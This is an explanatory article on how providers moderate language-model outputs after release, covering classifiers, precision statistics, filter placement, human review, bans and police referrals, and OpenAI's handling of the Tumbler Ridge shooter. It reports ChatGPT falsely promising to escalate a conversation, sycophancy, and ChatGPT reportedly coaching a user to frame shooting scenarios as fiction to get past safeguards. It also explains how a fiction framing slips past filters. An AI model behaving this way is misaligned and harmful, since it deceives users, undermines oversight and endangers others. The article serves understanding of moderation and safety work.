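# Reviewing the outputs of generative language models after release: moderation, user reports and community rules

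## What happens to a model's output after release

A generative language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a letter or a piece of code. Two widely used examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Before release, the company that runs a model, called its provider, chooses the training text, trains the model to refuse some requests, and tests the result. Together, these measures are called pre-deployment filtering. Post-release review covers every check that people or software make on the model's outputs once it is in public use. Providers, users, volunteer communities and platforms (sites where people post text, including text written by a model) all do some of this work.

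Providers need checks after release because testing beforehand has limits. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures arise only across the full range of real use, however long a model was tested in the laboratory.

### The points of control

There are eight points at which someone can influence an output, listed here in rough order.

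| Point | Who acts | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer's data staff | Source text, before the model exists |
| Refusal training | The provider's training staff | Sample requests and trial answers |
| Testing | The provider and outside experts | Answers to test prompts |
| Runtime filter | The provider's or an app builder's software | The request and the answer, at the moment of use |
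| Scanning of conversations | The provider's software, then its reviewers | Whole conversations, sometimes an account's history |
| User report | Anyone looking at the answer | What is on their screen |
| Platform removal | The platform's software and moderators | The post, the poster's account, readers' complaints |
| Community rule | Members and volunteer moderators | The post and the poster's record in the community |

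Leaving material out of the training data is the least precise of these measures, since it removes whole subjects rather than particular answers. A developer can exclude documents about nerve agents, but cannot use this method to keep a model from writing cruel letters, because the model learns to do that from ordinary prose.

Refusal training can make finer distinctions between requests. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions or planning help that could enable violence, but to still discuss violence for historical or educational purposes without the operational detail, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Providers then test whether the training works. Anthropic tries clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations; other Claude models grade the answers and people check the grades, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Providers also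 use tests to decide which later controls to build. Before launching a tool for operating computers, Anthropic found that the tool could help spammers, so it added new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

Anthropic's runtime filters operate while the user waits for an answer. They are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and each is designed to detect one type of harm. If a classifier detects an attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add an instruction to the standing text that Claude receives with the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, the system blocks the answer.

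Scanning is slower and can take more into account. OpenAI scans with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained staff then read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation. A message that looks harmless alone may belong to a worrying pattern across several conversations. Anthropic looks for such patterns by using software to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries for signs of trouble across an account.

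A provider has less information about how its model is used when another business builds an app on it. Anthropic lets that business decide whether to pass on user IDs, so the provider may see the text without knowing which of the app's customers typed it. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the developer sees no traffic at all. For this reason, Gahntz (2023), in *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here*, counts hosting as a further point of control. A site that distributes model files can refuse to host one, as Hugging Face did when it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan.

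### One answer, from chat to forum

In a hypothetical case, a man with a grudge asks a chatbot for an eyewitness account in which a named schoolteacher steals from the school's charity box. He says it is for a short story. The model writes two convincing paragraphs about a theft that never happened.

The measures taken before release had little to detect. There was no dangerous document to leave out of the training data, and a model trained to refuse harassment may well comply when the request is presented as a short story. The runtime filter checks the same request and answer, so the excuse may get past it too.

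While the text is still in the private chat, only the man and the provider can do anything about it, because the teacher doesn't know it exists and it hasn't yet reached the forum where it will end up. A scan might flag the conversation a week later, perhaps because he has since asked for four more versions and the names of the school's governors. A reviewer could then warn him or close his account.

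Next the man creates a shared link. Anyone with a link from a personal ChatGPT account can open it, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, and he cannot limit it to named people or set an expiry date. The page shows the conversation as it stood when he made or last updated the link. Viewers can report a shared conversation without signing in, as OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains, so people outside the conversation now have a way to complain about it for the first time. OpenAI can also disable sharing of specific content, which is one of the penalties in its *Transparency & content moderation*.

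Deleting the link to a shared conversation may not remove every copy. If a recipient has continued the conversation, their separate private version remains. Search engines and archives may hold other copies. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that shared Claude conversations had appeared in Google results, and that a nearly identical problem had earlier exposed almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. Claude chats are private by default, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), so somebody had created a public link to these conversations, often without understanding what that meant. OpenAI now says that it does not intend shared pages for search indexing. Google can remove a page from its own results, but only the site's owner can take it off the web, and other search engines may continue to list it, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To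 Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher also found more than 130,000 chatbot conversations on the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages.

Finally the man pastes the two paragraphs into a town forum. The moderators see an accusation against a named person, the poster's earlier posts, and complaints from readers, perhaps including the teacher. They can delete the post and suspend him. They do not see the prompt, the short-story excuse or the four other versions, and they may not realise that a model wrote the text. If the forum has a community rule against undisclosed AI writing, moderators can enforce it only once someone recognises the post as AI writing.

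A provider has no control over a copy of its model's output posted on a forum, but it can act on the account that generated the output if it learns of the post. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and ended with bans on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that had been promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel.

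### Removing an output, stopping a user, correcting a model

The forum can delete the accusation, and the provider can ban the man or retrain the model to handle such requests better. People often call all three "moderation", but none of them does the work of the other two. If the forum deletes the post, the man can generate another. If the provider bans him, the post stays up and the model will still help the next person who makes a similar request. Retraining the model doesn't remove the post or ban the man.

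When OpenAI bans a user, it may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Correcting a model, by contrast, changes the output for every user. In April 2025 OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because the new version was sycophantic, validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. The users had broken no rule, so OpenAI had no grounds to ban them, and deleting individual answers would not have stopped the model from producing more.

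Choosing among these aims requires deciding who was at fault, which can be hard. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The model supplied code that removed entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing everything. That case calls for a correction to the model. In another case, a user had the model polish a plea for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan classes any use of the message to mislead someone as human misuse, which may lead to action against the account. But the model had earlier cautioned against asking for money and then wrote the message anyway. Banning the user would not stop the model from complying on a second attempt, so the case seems to call for both a ban and a correction to the model.

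A flag can serve more than one purpose. At Anthropic, the staff who detect harmful outputs can pass them to the teams that train the model. Those teams may then adjust the reward models, which score answers during training, or change the deployed model's standing instructions.

### What social media had that a chat lacks

Most of these tools come from the moderation of user posts. TechTarget's *6 types of AI content moderation and how they work* describes how websites have long checked posts before publication, after publication, when a reader complains, or by letting members vote. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that classifiers now review posts first on almost all the major social networks, while people handle edge cases and appeals and label training data. Model providers adopted many of these methods with few changes. OpenAI's list of methods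 and penalties includes blocklists, user reports, warnings, account restrictions and appeals, and would also suit a social network.

A private chat with a language model lacks the audience that a public post has. A public post reaches people who never asked for it, and those who object can report it or reply. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) cites research in which bystanders reduced racist slurs on Twitter. Bystanders are unreliable, since each person feels less responsible as their number grows, but a public site has plenty of them. In the case of the invented accusation, the only witness was the man who wanted it, and the person it could harm was not there.

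Users who are harmed are not reliable witnesses to a model's faults. Sheahan had AI models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood was worsening, then judge whether ChatGPT had contributed. Conversations flagged this way were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Users seemed unable to perceive some of these breaches.

Even a user who notices a problem may complain in the wrong place. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which for nearly a month had encouraged his belief that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review.

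The search-engine leaks give some idea of what outsiders notice once they can read a chatbot's conversations. The newsletter item *Grok AI Chats Accidentally Indexed, Now Searchable on Google* relays that Forbes found requests for fentanyl instructions and suicide methods among indexed conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI's rules forbid using Grok for life-threatening instructions, but no outsider could complain until the links became public. The leaks don't reliably show how common such requests are, because they contain only what people chose to share.

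When a social network removes a post after an hour, it keeps the post from everyone who would have read it later. In a private chat, the only reader has usually seen the answer before any reviewer opens the conversation. Scanning conversations afterwards can therefore help to stop a user or correct a model, but it rarely removes an answer in time. Unlike social networks, however, providers can retrain the model that wrote the text.

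### Counting hits and misses

Without bystanders, a provider depends heavily on software to pick out the conversations a reviewer should read. Four measures help assess how well the software does this. Prevalence is the share of all conversations that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking conversations that the software flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that break the rule.

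Suppose a provider scans a million conversations, of which 1,000 break a rule:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is 0.1%, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 1%. That sounds like a good classifier, yet precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve flags point at someone who did nothing wrong. The cause is the sheer number of harmless conversations, as the general relation makes plain:

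precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If 10% of conversations broke the rule, the same classifier would reach a precision of about 91%. Sheahan compared several AI judges by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a test set with a larger share of bad behaviour than live traffic. The more capable judges scored higher. This is a reasonable way to rank judges, but their precision would be lower in live use if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same.

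The number of missed conversations, 100, is the hardest figure in the table to obtain. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading what the software flagged. To estimate recall, they must also read conversations it did not flag, and in this example only about one in 10,000 of those breaks the rule. A provider can also miss problems it is not looking for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI failed to see how widespread disturbing conversations had become because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for self-harm or distress.

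Raw totals are hard to interpret. OpenAI disclosed that it had reported users to the police or another authority more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and did not say how many conversations were behind the total. A rise in a later quarter could come from more dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for reporting users. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said which metrics it will contain.

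## Automated detection of outputs that need review

People have hundreds of millions of safe interactions with ChatGPT every day, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). No staff could read them all, so software has to pick out the few conversations for people to review. Providers use four main tools: hash-matching, blocklists, trained classifiers and language models given a written policy.

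OpenAI uses hash-matching to compare all images and videos that people upload to its consumer services with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material, according to its *DSA Transparency Report*, published under the EU's Digital Services Act. The method is of little use for text that a model has just written, because new text has no fingerprint on file. New images have none either, so OpenAI also runs classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, on the same uploads.

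A blocklist is a list of banned items, such as words or web addresses, that software can look up. OpenAI uses lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material online, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Looking up an address is quick, and the result is rarely disputable. Word lists are less precise because a threat and a news report about it may contain the same words.

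To train a classifier, staff label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier is never given the policy and has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use, works this way and scores each text separately for categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but OpenAI must retrain them whenever the policy changes.

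A policy-reading model takes in a written policy and the text to be judged, then produces a verdict with its reasoning, so staff can change the rule by editing the policy. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that are either fine-tuned for the task or only given instructions, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

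This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses a small classifier with high recall to pick out text on the subject, and Safety Reasoner examines only that text.

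### From a score to a flag

Automated systems flag content when its score reaches a chosen threshold. The social network Bluesky publishes its thresholds for images. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how a commercial classifier returns 128 scores for each image, and Bluesky's software adds a self-harm label if the relevant score is at least 0.96. An image that scores 0.95 gets no self-harm label, even if the problem would be obvious to a person.

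Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless material. The right setting depends partly on what happens to flagged material. A provider might accept a low threshold for sending a conversation to a reviewer, who can dismiss a false alarm, but want a much higher one for blocking an answer. Some consequences don't require a reviewer. For example, OpenAI's software records each account's violations and automatically warns users that their accounts may be closed.

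### Risks that no single message reveals

A classifier that scores one message at a time can't use earlier messages to judge risk. It will treat a question about the height of a bridge the same way whether it comes from a tourist or from someone who wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that long conversations also weaken the model's own safeguards, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

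Rereading a user's whole history with every new message would be slow and intrusive, so providers use summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, introduced Anthropic's summary-based method, which was still early research at the time. OpenAI now has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern.

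In OpenAI's internal tests, its recent changes improved safe responses across several conversations by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The company gave no starting rates, so the gains are hard to judge. A rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements. The tests measured how ChatGPT replied, not whether a scan would have alerted a reviewer. The summaries' factual accuracy was good on average, at 4.34 out of 5, but a mistaken note about someone's state of mind could affect how ChatGPT responds to them in a later conversation.

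### An illustrative day with a billion messages

The numbers in this example don't describe any real provider. Suppose that people send a billion messages in a day, that 1 in 100,000 seriously breaks the rules, and that a classifier has a recall of 95%. The table compares two false positive rates.

| | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
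| Correct flags | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Missed violations | 500 | 500 |
| False flags | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 49% |

At the higher rate, more than 99 of every 100 flags are false. If a reviewer spent one minute on each, the day's flags would take about 2,100 people eight hours. Raising recall to 100% would barely change this, because it would add only 500 correct flags to a million false ones. Cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold would raise precision to nearly half.

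A false positive rate of 0.1% is realistic for at least one commercial filter. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, tested the filter by replaying 150,454 real inputs from two days of traffic. The filter wrongly blocked between 0.09% and 0.12% of them, depending on the set-up. Privacy rules barred people from reading the traffic, so the study relied on software-generated labels to determine which blocks were wrong.

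OpenAI's two-stage arrangement is one way to get closer to the lower rate. Suppose a policy-reading model checks the million flagged messages, clears 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 95% of the real violations. About 9,000 correct flags and 10,000 false ones remain, a precision of 47%, but 475 more violations are missed. Clearing 99% would be difficult, because the harmless messages that reach this stage resemble violations closely enough that the first classifier flagged them.

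Checking only flagged messages takes far less computing power than checking all of them. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, took an average of 0.87 seconds to judge a text-only post against a full policy on a single high-end processor. At that speed, checking a billion messages a day would require about 10,000 such processors, while checking only the million flagged ones would require about ten.

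### Checking the request, the answer or both

The July 2026 study by Microsoft and Goodfire was mainly about where to put a runtime filter. For its main test set, trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging in severity from safe to high. The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with outside filters switched off, and annotators rated the prompts and the answers. Microsoft's own filter then blocked whatever it rated as medium or high severity.

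The team repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of user queries to a chatbot. This time GPT-5 wrote the answers, a different filter screened them and language models did the grading.

Hu and colleagues used two main measures, both based on what the customer sees. Usefulness is the share of all prompts for which the customer sees a harmless and relevant answer, and harmful exposure is the share for which the customer sees a harmful one.

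| What the filter checks | Usefulness, Microsoft set | Harmful exposure, Microsoft set | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Harmful exposure, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.68% | 95.8% | 1.33% |
| Request only | 47.8% | 1.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% |
| Answer only | 85.7% | 2.40% | 92.6% | 0.62% |
| Request and answer | 45.8% | 0.96% | 83.2% | 0.19% |
| Answer, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.40% | 96.0% | 0.62% |

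Checking requests made the models much less useful, probably because they could already handle most of the dangerous prompts safely. The filter blocked requests that would otherwise have received a sensible refusal or a harmless answer. Checking only the answers avoided much of this loss but let through more harm.

The answer filter's results on the Microsoft set look weaker as counts than as percentages. Without filtering, 46 answers were harmful. The filter blocked 16 of them, a recall of about 35%. It also blocked 104 harmless, relevant answers, so its precision was about 13%.

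Rewriting recovers most of those lost answers. The system has a small model rewrite each flagged answer instead of blocking it, then runs the filter again. Human reviewers judged all 117 rewritten answers that the system displayed to be safe and relevant. The 30 harmful answers were not rewritten because the filter had never flagged them. In a selection of rewrites, the researchers found that rewriting had also removed some useful information, such as crisis-line details from answers touching on self-harm.

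The best placement of checks depends on how much harmful exposure a provider will accept. On the Microsoft set, checking only answers is best at a limit of 2.4%, and checking only requests is best between 1.28% and 2.4%. Between 0.96% and 1.28%, the provider has to check both. No placement met a limit below 0.96%.

These rates come from prompts written to be difficult, and the differences in ordinary traffic are far smaller. In the replay of real inputs, switching from checking both prompts and answers to checking only answers cut wrongful blocks from 0.118% to 0.093% of traffic. The harmful share of the answers shown rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%. Over a billion prompts, that would mean roughly 250,000 fewer wrongful blocks and 13,000 more harmful answers. The second estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a difference of about two answers in the sample.

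The study covered only single exchanges in English. Checking answers also has practical drawbacks, since the user must either wait for the complete answer or risk seeing part of it disappear. If the model is acting as an agent, it may have sent an email or deleted a file before the filter checks its reply.

Requests matter more for scanning after the event than these results might suggest. When a model refuses to help plan an attack, its answer is harmless, so a provider that scans only answers would never learn that somebody had asked.

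### General models as moderators

Two benchmarks from September 2026 tested how well language models judge content. One, by Majumdar and colleagues, used 4,000 Bluesky posts, often with images. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled most of their disagreements. The error rates may not carry over to a provider's traffic, because the benchmark used social media posts rather than chatbot answers.

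The most striking failures came when the team guided the models with examples of Bluesky's past decisions. Several models flagged between 20% and 55% of a random sample of posts, while human annotators flagged 2.4%. Meta's Llama 4 flagged 23% when its examples were typical of each kind of violation, and 49% when they were chosen for their similarity to the post under review. The researchers suspect that the similar examples led models to match superficial features, such as a word or a visual cue. Posts wrongly flagged as rude made up 43% of all false alarms in this part of the study.

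Most models performed much better with written rules. Given Bluesky's full policy, Llama 4 flagged 6.7% of the random posts. Adding specific rules and exceptions to bare category descriptions roughly halved the flagging rates. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%. Bluesky's own moderation system made no false flags in the sample, but its recall was only 12%.

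That recall is clearly better than that of Bluesky's system, but the false positive rate is still too high for scanning a billion messages. Gemini's results imply a rate of about 1.3%, 13 times the higher rate in the illustrative example. The sample also contained only about two dozen violating posts, so each one changes recall by around four percentage points.

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what the policy means. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma 4 classed it as a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 cleared it under the protection for provocative political opinion. When two of the researchers reviewed a set of such disputes and chose the better decision in each, they often disagreed. A recall of 67% therefore means that 67% of the posts these annotators considered violations were caught.

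### How far to trust a confidence score

If a model's confidence is reliable, a provider can let it handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. In *Safety-Flag*, Yibo Hu (2026) tested this with about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, including user prompts, chatbot answers and statements about social groups. Half the items were harmful. The main comparison covered six general models and four guards, which are models trained specifically for moderation.

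The general models made very different kinds of mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. All six were overconfident, meaning that they were right less often than their confidence scores implied. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time on items to which it assigns 90% confidence.

A simple correction called temperature scaling makes the scores more honest. It takes the logarithm of the odds that a model gives to "flag" and divides it by a constant, T, fitted on labelled examples:

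corrected log-odds = log(P(flag) ÷ P(don't flag)) ÷ T

For Llama 3.1 8B, the best T was 9. A raw confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6. Dividing this by 9 gives 0.51, which corresponds to a confidence of 62%. Across the six models, the correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

The correction doesn't change any decision, since a score above 50% stays above 50%. It also doesn't change how the items rank by confidence, which determines which ones a reviewer would see. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the items for human review, Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8%. OLMo's was still 25%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

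A provider also has to recalibrate such scores for its live traffic, because the probability that a message is harmful depends on how common harmful messages are. On a test set where half the items are harmful, a calibrated confidence of 90% means that the evidence favours "harmful" by 9 to 1. If only 1 message in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.009% that the message is harmful.

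Rarity also affects which model is the better choice. Hu expresses the cost of a moderator's errors as

cost = (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate + prevalence × miss weight × miss rate

where the miss weight says how many false alarms one missed violation is worth. Qwen 2.5 32B was the most accurate model in the test, with a false alarm rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%. OLMo's rates were 9.8% and 54.1%. With a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, Qwen would be the cheaper of the two only if a miss were at least 19,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For a rude remark that would be absurd, but for a planned shooting some people would accept it. Much of the argument over automated scanning is about this weight, and no benchmark can supply it.

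The two September benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on dedicated guards. In Safety-Flag, the guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general model. On Bluesky, Meta's Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies when it applied its own rules, and did worse overall than the general model it was built from. Differences in the test material probably explain much of the conflict. Safety-Flag drew heavily on prompts and chatbot answers, which guards are built to judge, whereas the Bluesky posts included images and were judged under different rules. Guards also miss some kinds of harm. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types, missed half of the harmful items in Safety-Flag.

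Hu's general models were small and several generations old, so their exact error rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. For newer models too, being accurate is different from identifying which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Civil liberties and the case for scanning

Civil-liberties groups object that automated moderation makes mistakes on a huge scale and that these mistakes affect some people more than others. York and McSherry (2026) make this case on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. They describe lost human-rights documentation, suppressed LGBTQ content and poor performance in languages with little training data. Their evidence comes from social networks, where software removes public posts, but a classifier that makes errors on posts in a dialect will probably make them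 on chats in that dialect too.

According to EFF's account of leaked documents, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This most plausibly means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, a precision of only 23%, though it could also be read as saying that the software deleted 77% of all nonviolent posts in Arabic.

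An overall false positive rate can hide a high error rate in one language. If 1% of messages are in a language where the classifier wrongly flags one message in twenty, those mistakes add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, even though people who write in that language would be wrongly flagged often. Providers can narrow the gap between languages. OpenAI reports that a 2024 update to its moderation model improved results in 98% of the languages it tested. It also reports that the new model performs better in ten languages than the old one did in English, though Arabic and Swahili are not among them.

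Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. Platforms have often refused to explain their automated moderation or made misleading statements about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. EFF wants companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias and let people appeal to a human. It also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards under which companies should use automation to identify content for review or remove it only when they have high confidence in its accuracy. A scan with a precision of 1% would probably not meet this standard.

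The first argument for automation is scale. Without automation, a provider would have to rely on user reports, and private chats have no bystanders to make them. EFF itself accepts that automation can spare human moderators from some disturbing material, although the people who label training data must look at similar material. It asks for software that assists moderators rather than replacing them.

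Automation can also protect privacy if it results in fewer people reading private conversations. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* that its experts review material only when a classifier has flagged possible child sexual abuse. The amount of protection depends on the classifier's precision. In the illustrative example, a false positive rate of 0.1% would send reviewers a million harmless messages a day, and a rate of 0.001% would send them 10,000.

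However, protecting privacy can make accountability harder. Microsoft's researchers were not allowed to read customers' messages, so they could not check whether the software had labelled them correctly. Measuring recall would intrude further, because it would require reading private conversations that nothing had flagged.

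## Human review, account bans and referrals to police

The OpenAI staff who read flagged conversations also decide what should happen to the user. Most of their decisions are shared only with the user, but in a small number of cases OpenAI tells the police. The table shows the process OpenAI described in April 2026, along with the automatic warnings it uses.

| Step | What it requires | What OpenAI does |
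|---|---|---|
| Flag | A signal from a classifier, blocklist or other tool | Sends the conversation or account to a reviewer |
| Dismissal | No violation, or a low risk | Closes the case or gives it low priority |
| Warning | A recorded violation | Tells the user that the account may close |
| Ban | A serious enough breach of the usage policies | Disables the account and looks for others by the same person |
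| Deeper investigation | Signs of potentially serious harm in the real world | Assesses the risk against structured criteria |
| Referral | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Notifies the police |
| Appeal | A request from the user | Reviews the penalty |

The steps don't always come in this order. OpenAI can ban someone while its investigators are still assessing the risk.

OpenAI's reviewers can look at the surrounding conversation and at relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits their access to user information, has them work in secure systems and holds them to confidentiality rules. Its description leaves out how far back they may read, how long they spend on a case and how often two reviewers would reach the same decision.

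Human reviewers have to judge a user's intentions from text. A request for details of a past school shooting could come from a student writing an essay or from someone planning an attack. Reviewers can't check whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a classmate. Earlier messages may settle the question, but only if the user has written something revealing.

Bans and referrals also require different judgments. To ban someone, a reviewer compares what the user has already written with OpenAI's rules, while staff considering a referral have to predict what the user will do next, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigations team and the legal department set and apply the standards for referrals (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Both report to him.

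OpenAI has added measures that stop short of calling the police. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may alert them if its software and reviewers detect possible acute distress. In April 2026 the company announced a similar option that would let adults name a trusted contact. In October it announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person, as Rijo reports.

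Users can appeal against a penalty, and OpenAI reviews the appeal "to confirm the outcome". It does not say whether a different reviewer handles the case, and it does not mention any appeal against a referral to the police. A user may not know about a referral until the police contact them.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

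OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered a ban and a referral to police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policy but did not refer the case because, in O'Leary's words, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

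The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and that OpenAI staff had debated calling the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police.

She then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not detect it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

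OpenAI's threshold for a referral had been "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a company statement quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson PC, the law firm representing victims. OpenAI later made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, details to which the old criteria had presumably given more weight. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

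O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to several months before her letter, so at least part of it probably came before the attack. OpenAI had already closed the case by then, and new criteria could help only if someone reopened it. In her letter, O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, regular checks of the software's thresholds and a direct point of contact for Canadian police, but not a new review of people whom OpenAI had already banned for violence.

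In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March 2026. Victims and families filed seven suits in a federal court in San Francisco in April, and 30 people who were present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed more in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

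The province itself sued on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to repay public money spent on the recovery and the court to order changes in how the company handles violent conversations. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) describes these aims in the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*.

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence for not telling the police what it had found. They also argue that the model Van Rootselaar used, GPT-4o, was a defective product that accepted and reinforced violent thinking instead of discouraging it. Victims and families accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooting.

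Who made the decision in June 2025 is in dispute. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In the September suits, they add that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled that recommendation. One plaintiff, a teacher, makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the teacher believes it is true but does not know it first-hand.

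Kwon told Bond that political and public-relations concerns had played no role in the original decision, and that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in it. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not directly address whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

Other allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote. The US magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fictional. It later reported, quoting several unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested how to improve it. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes both reports.

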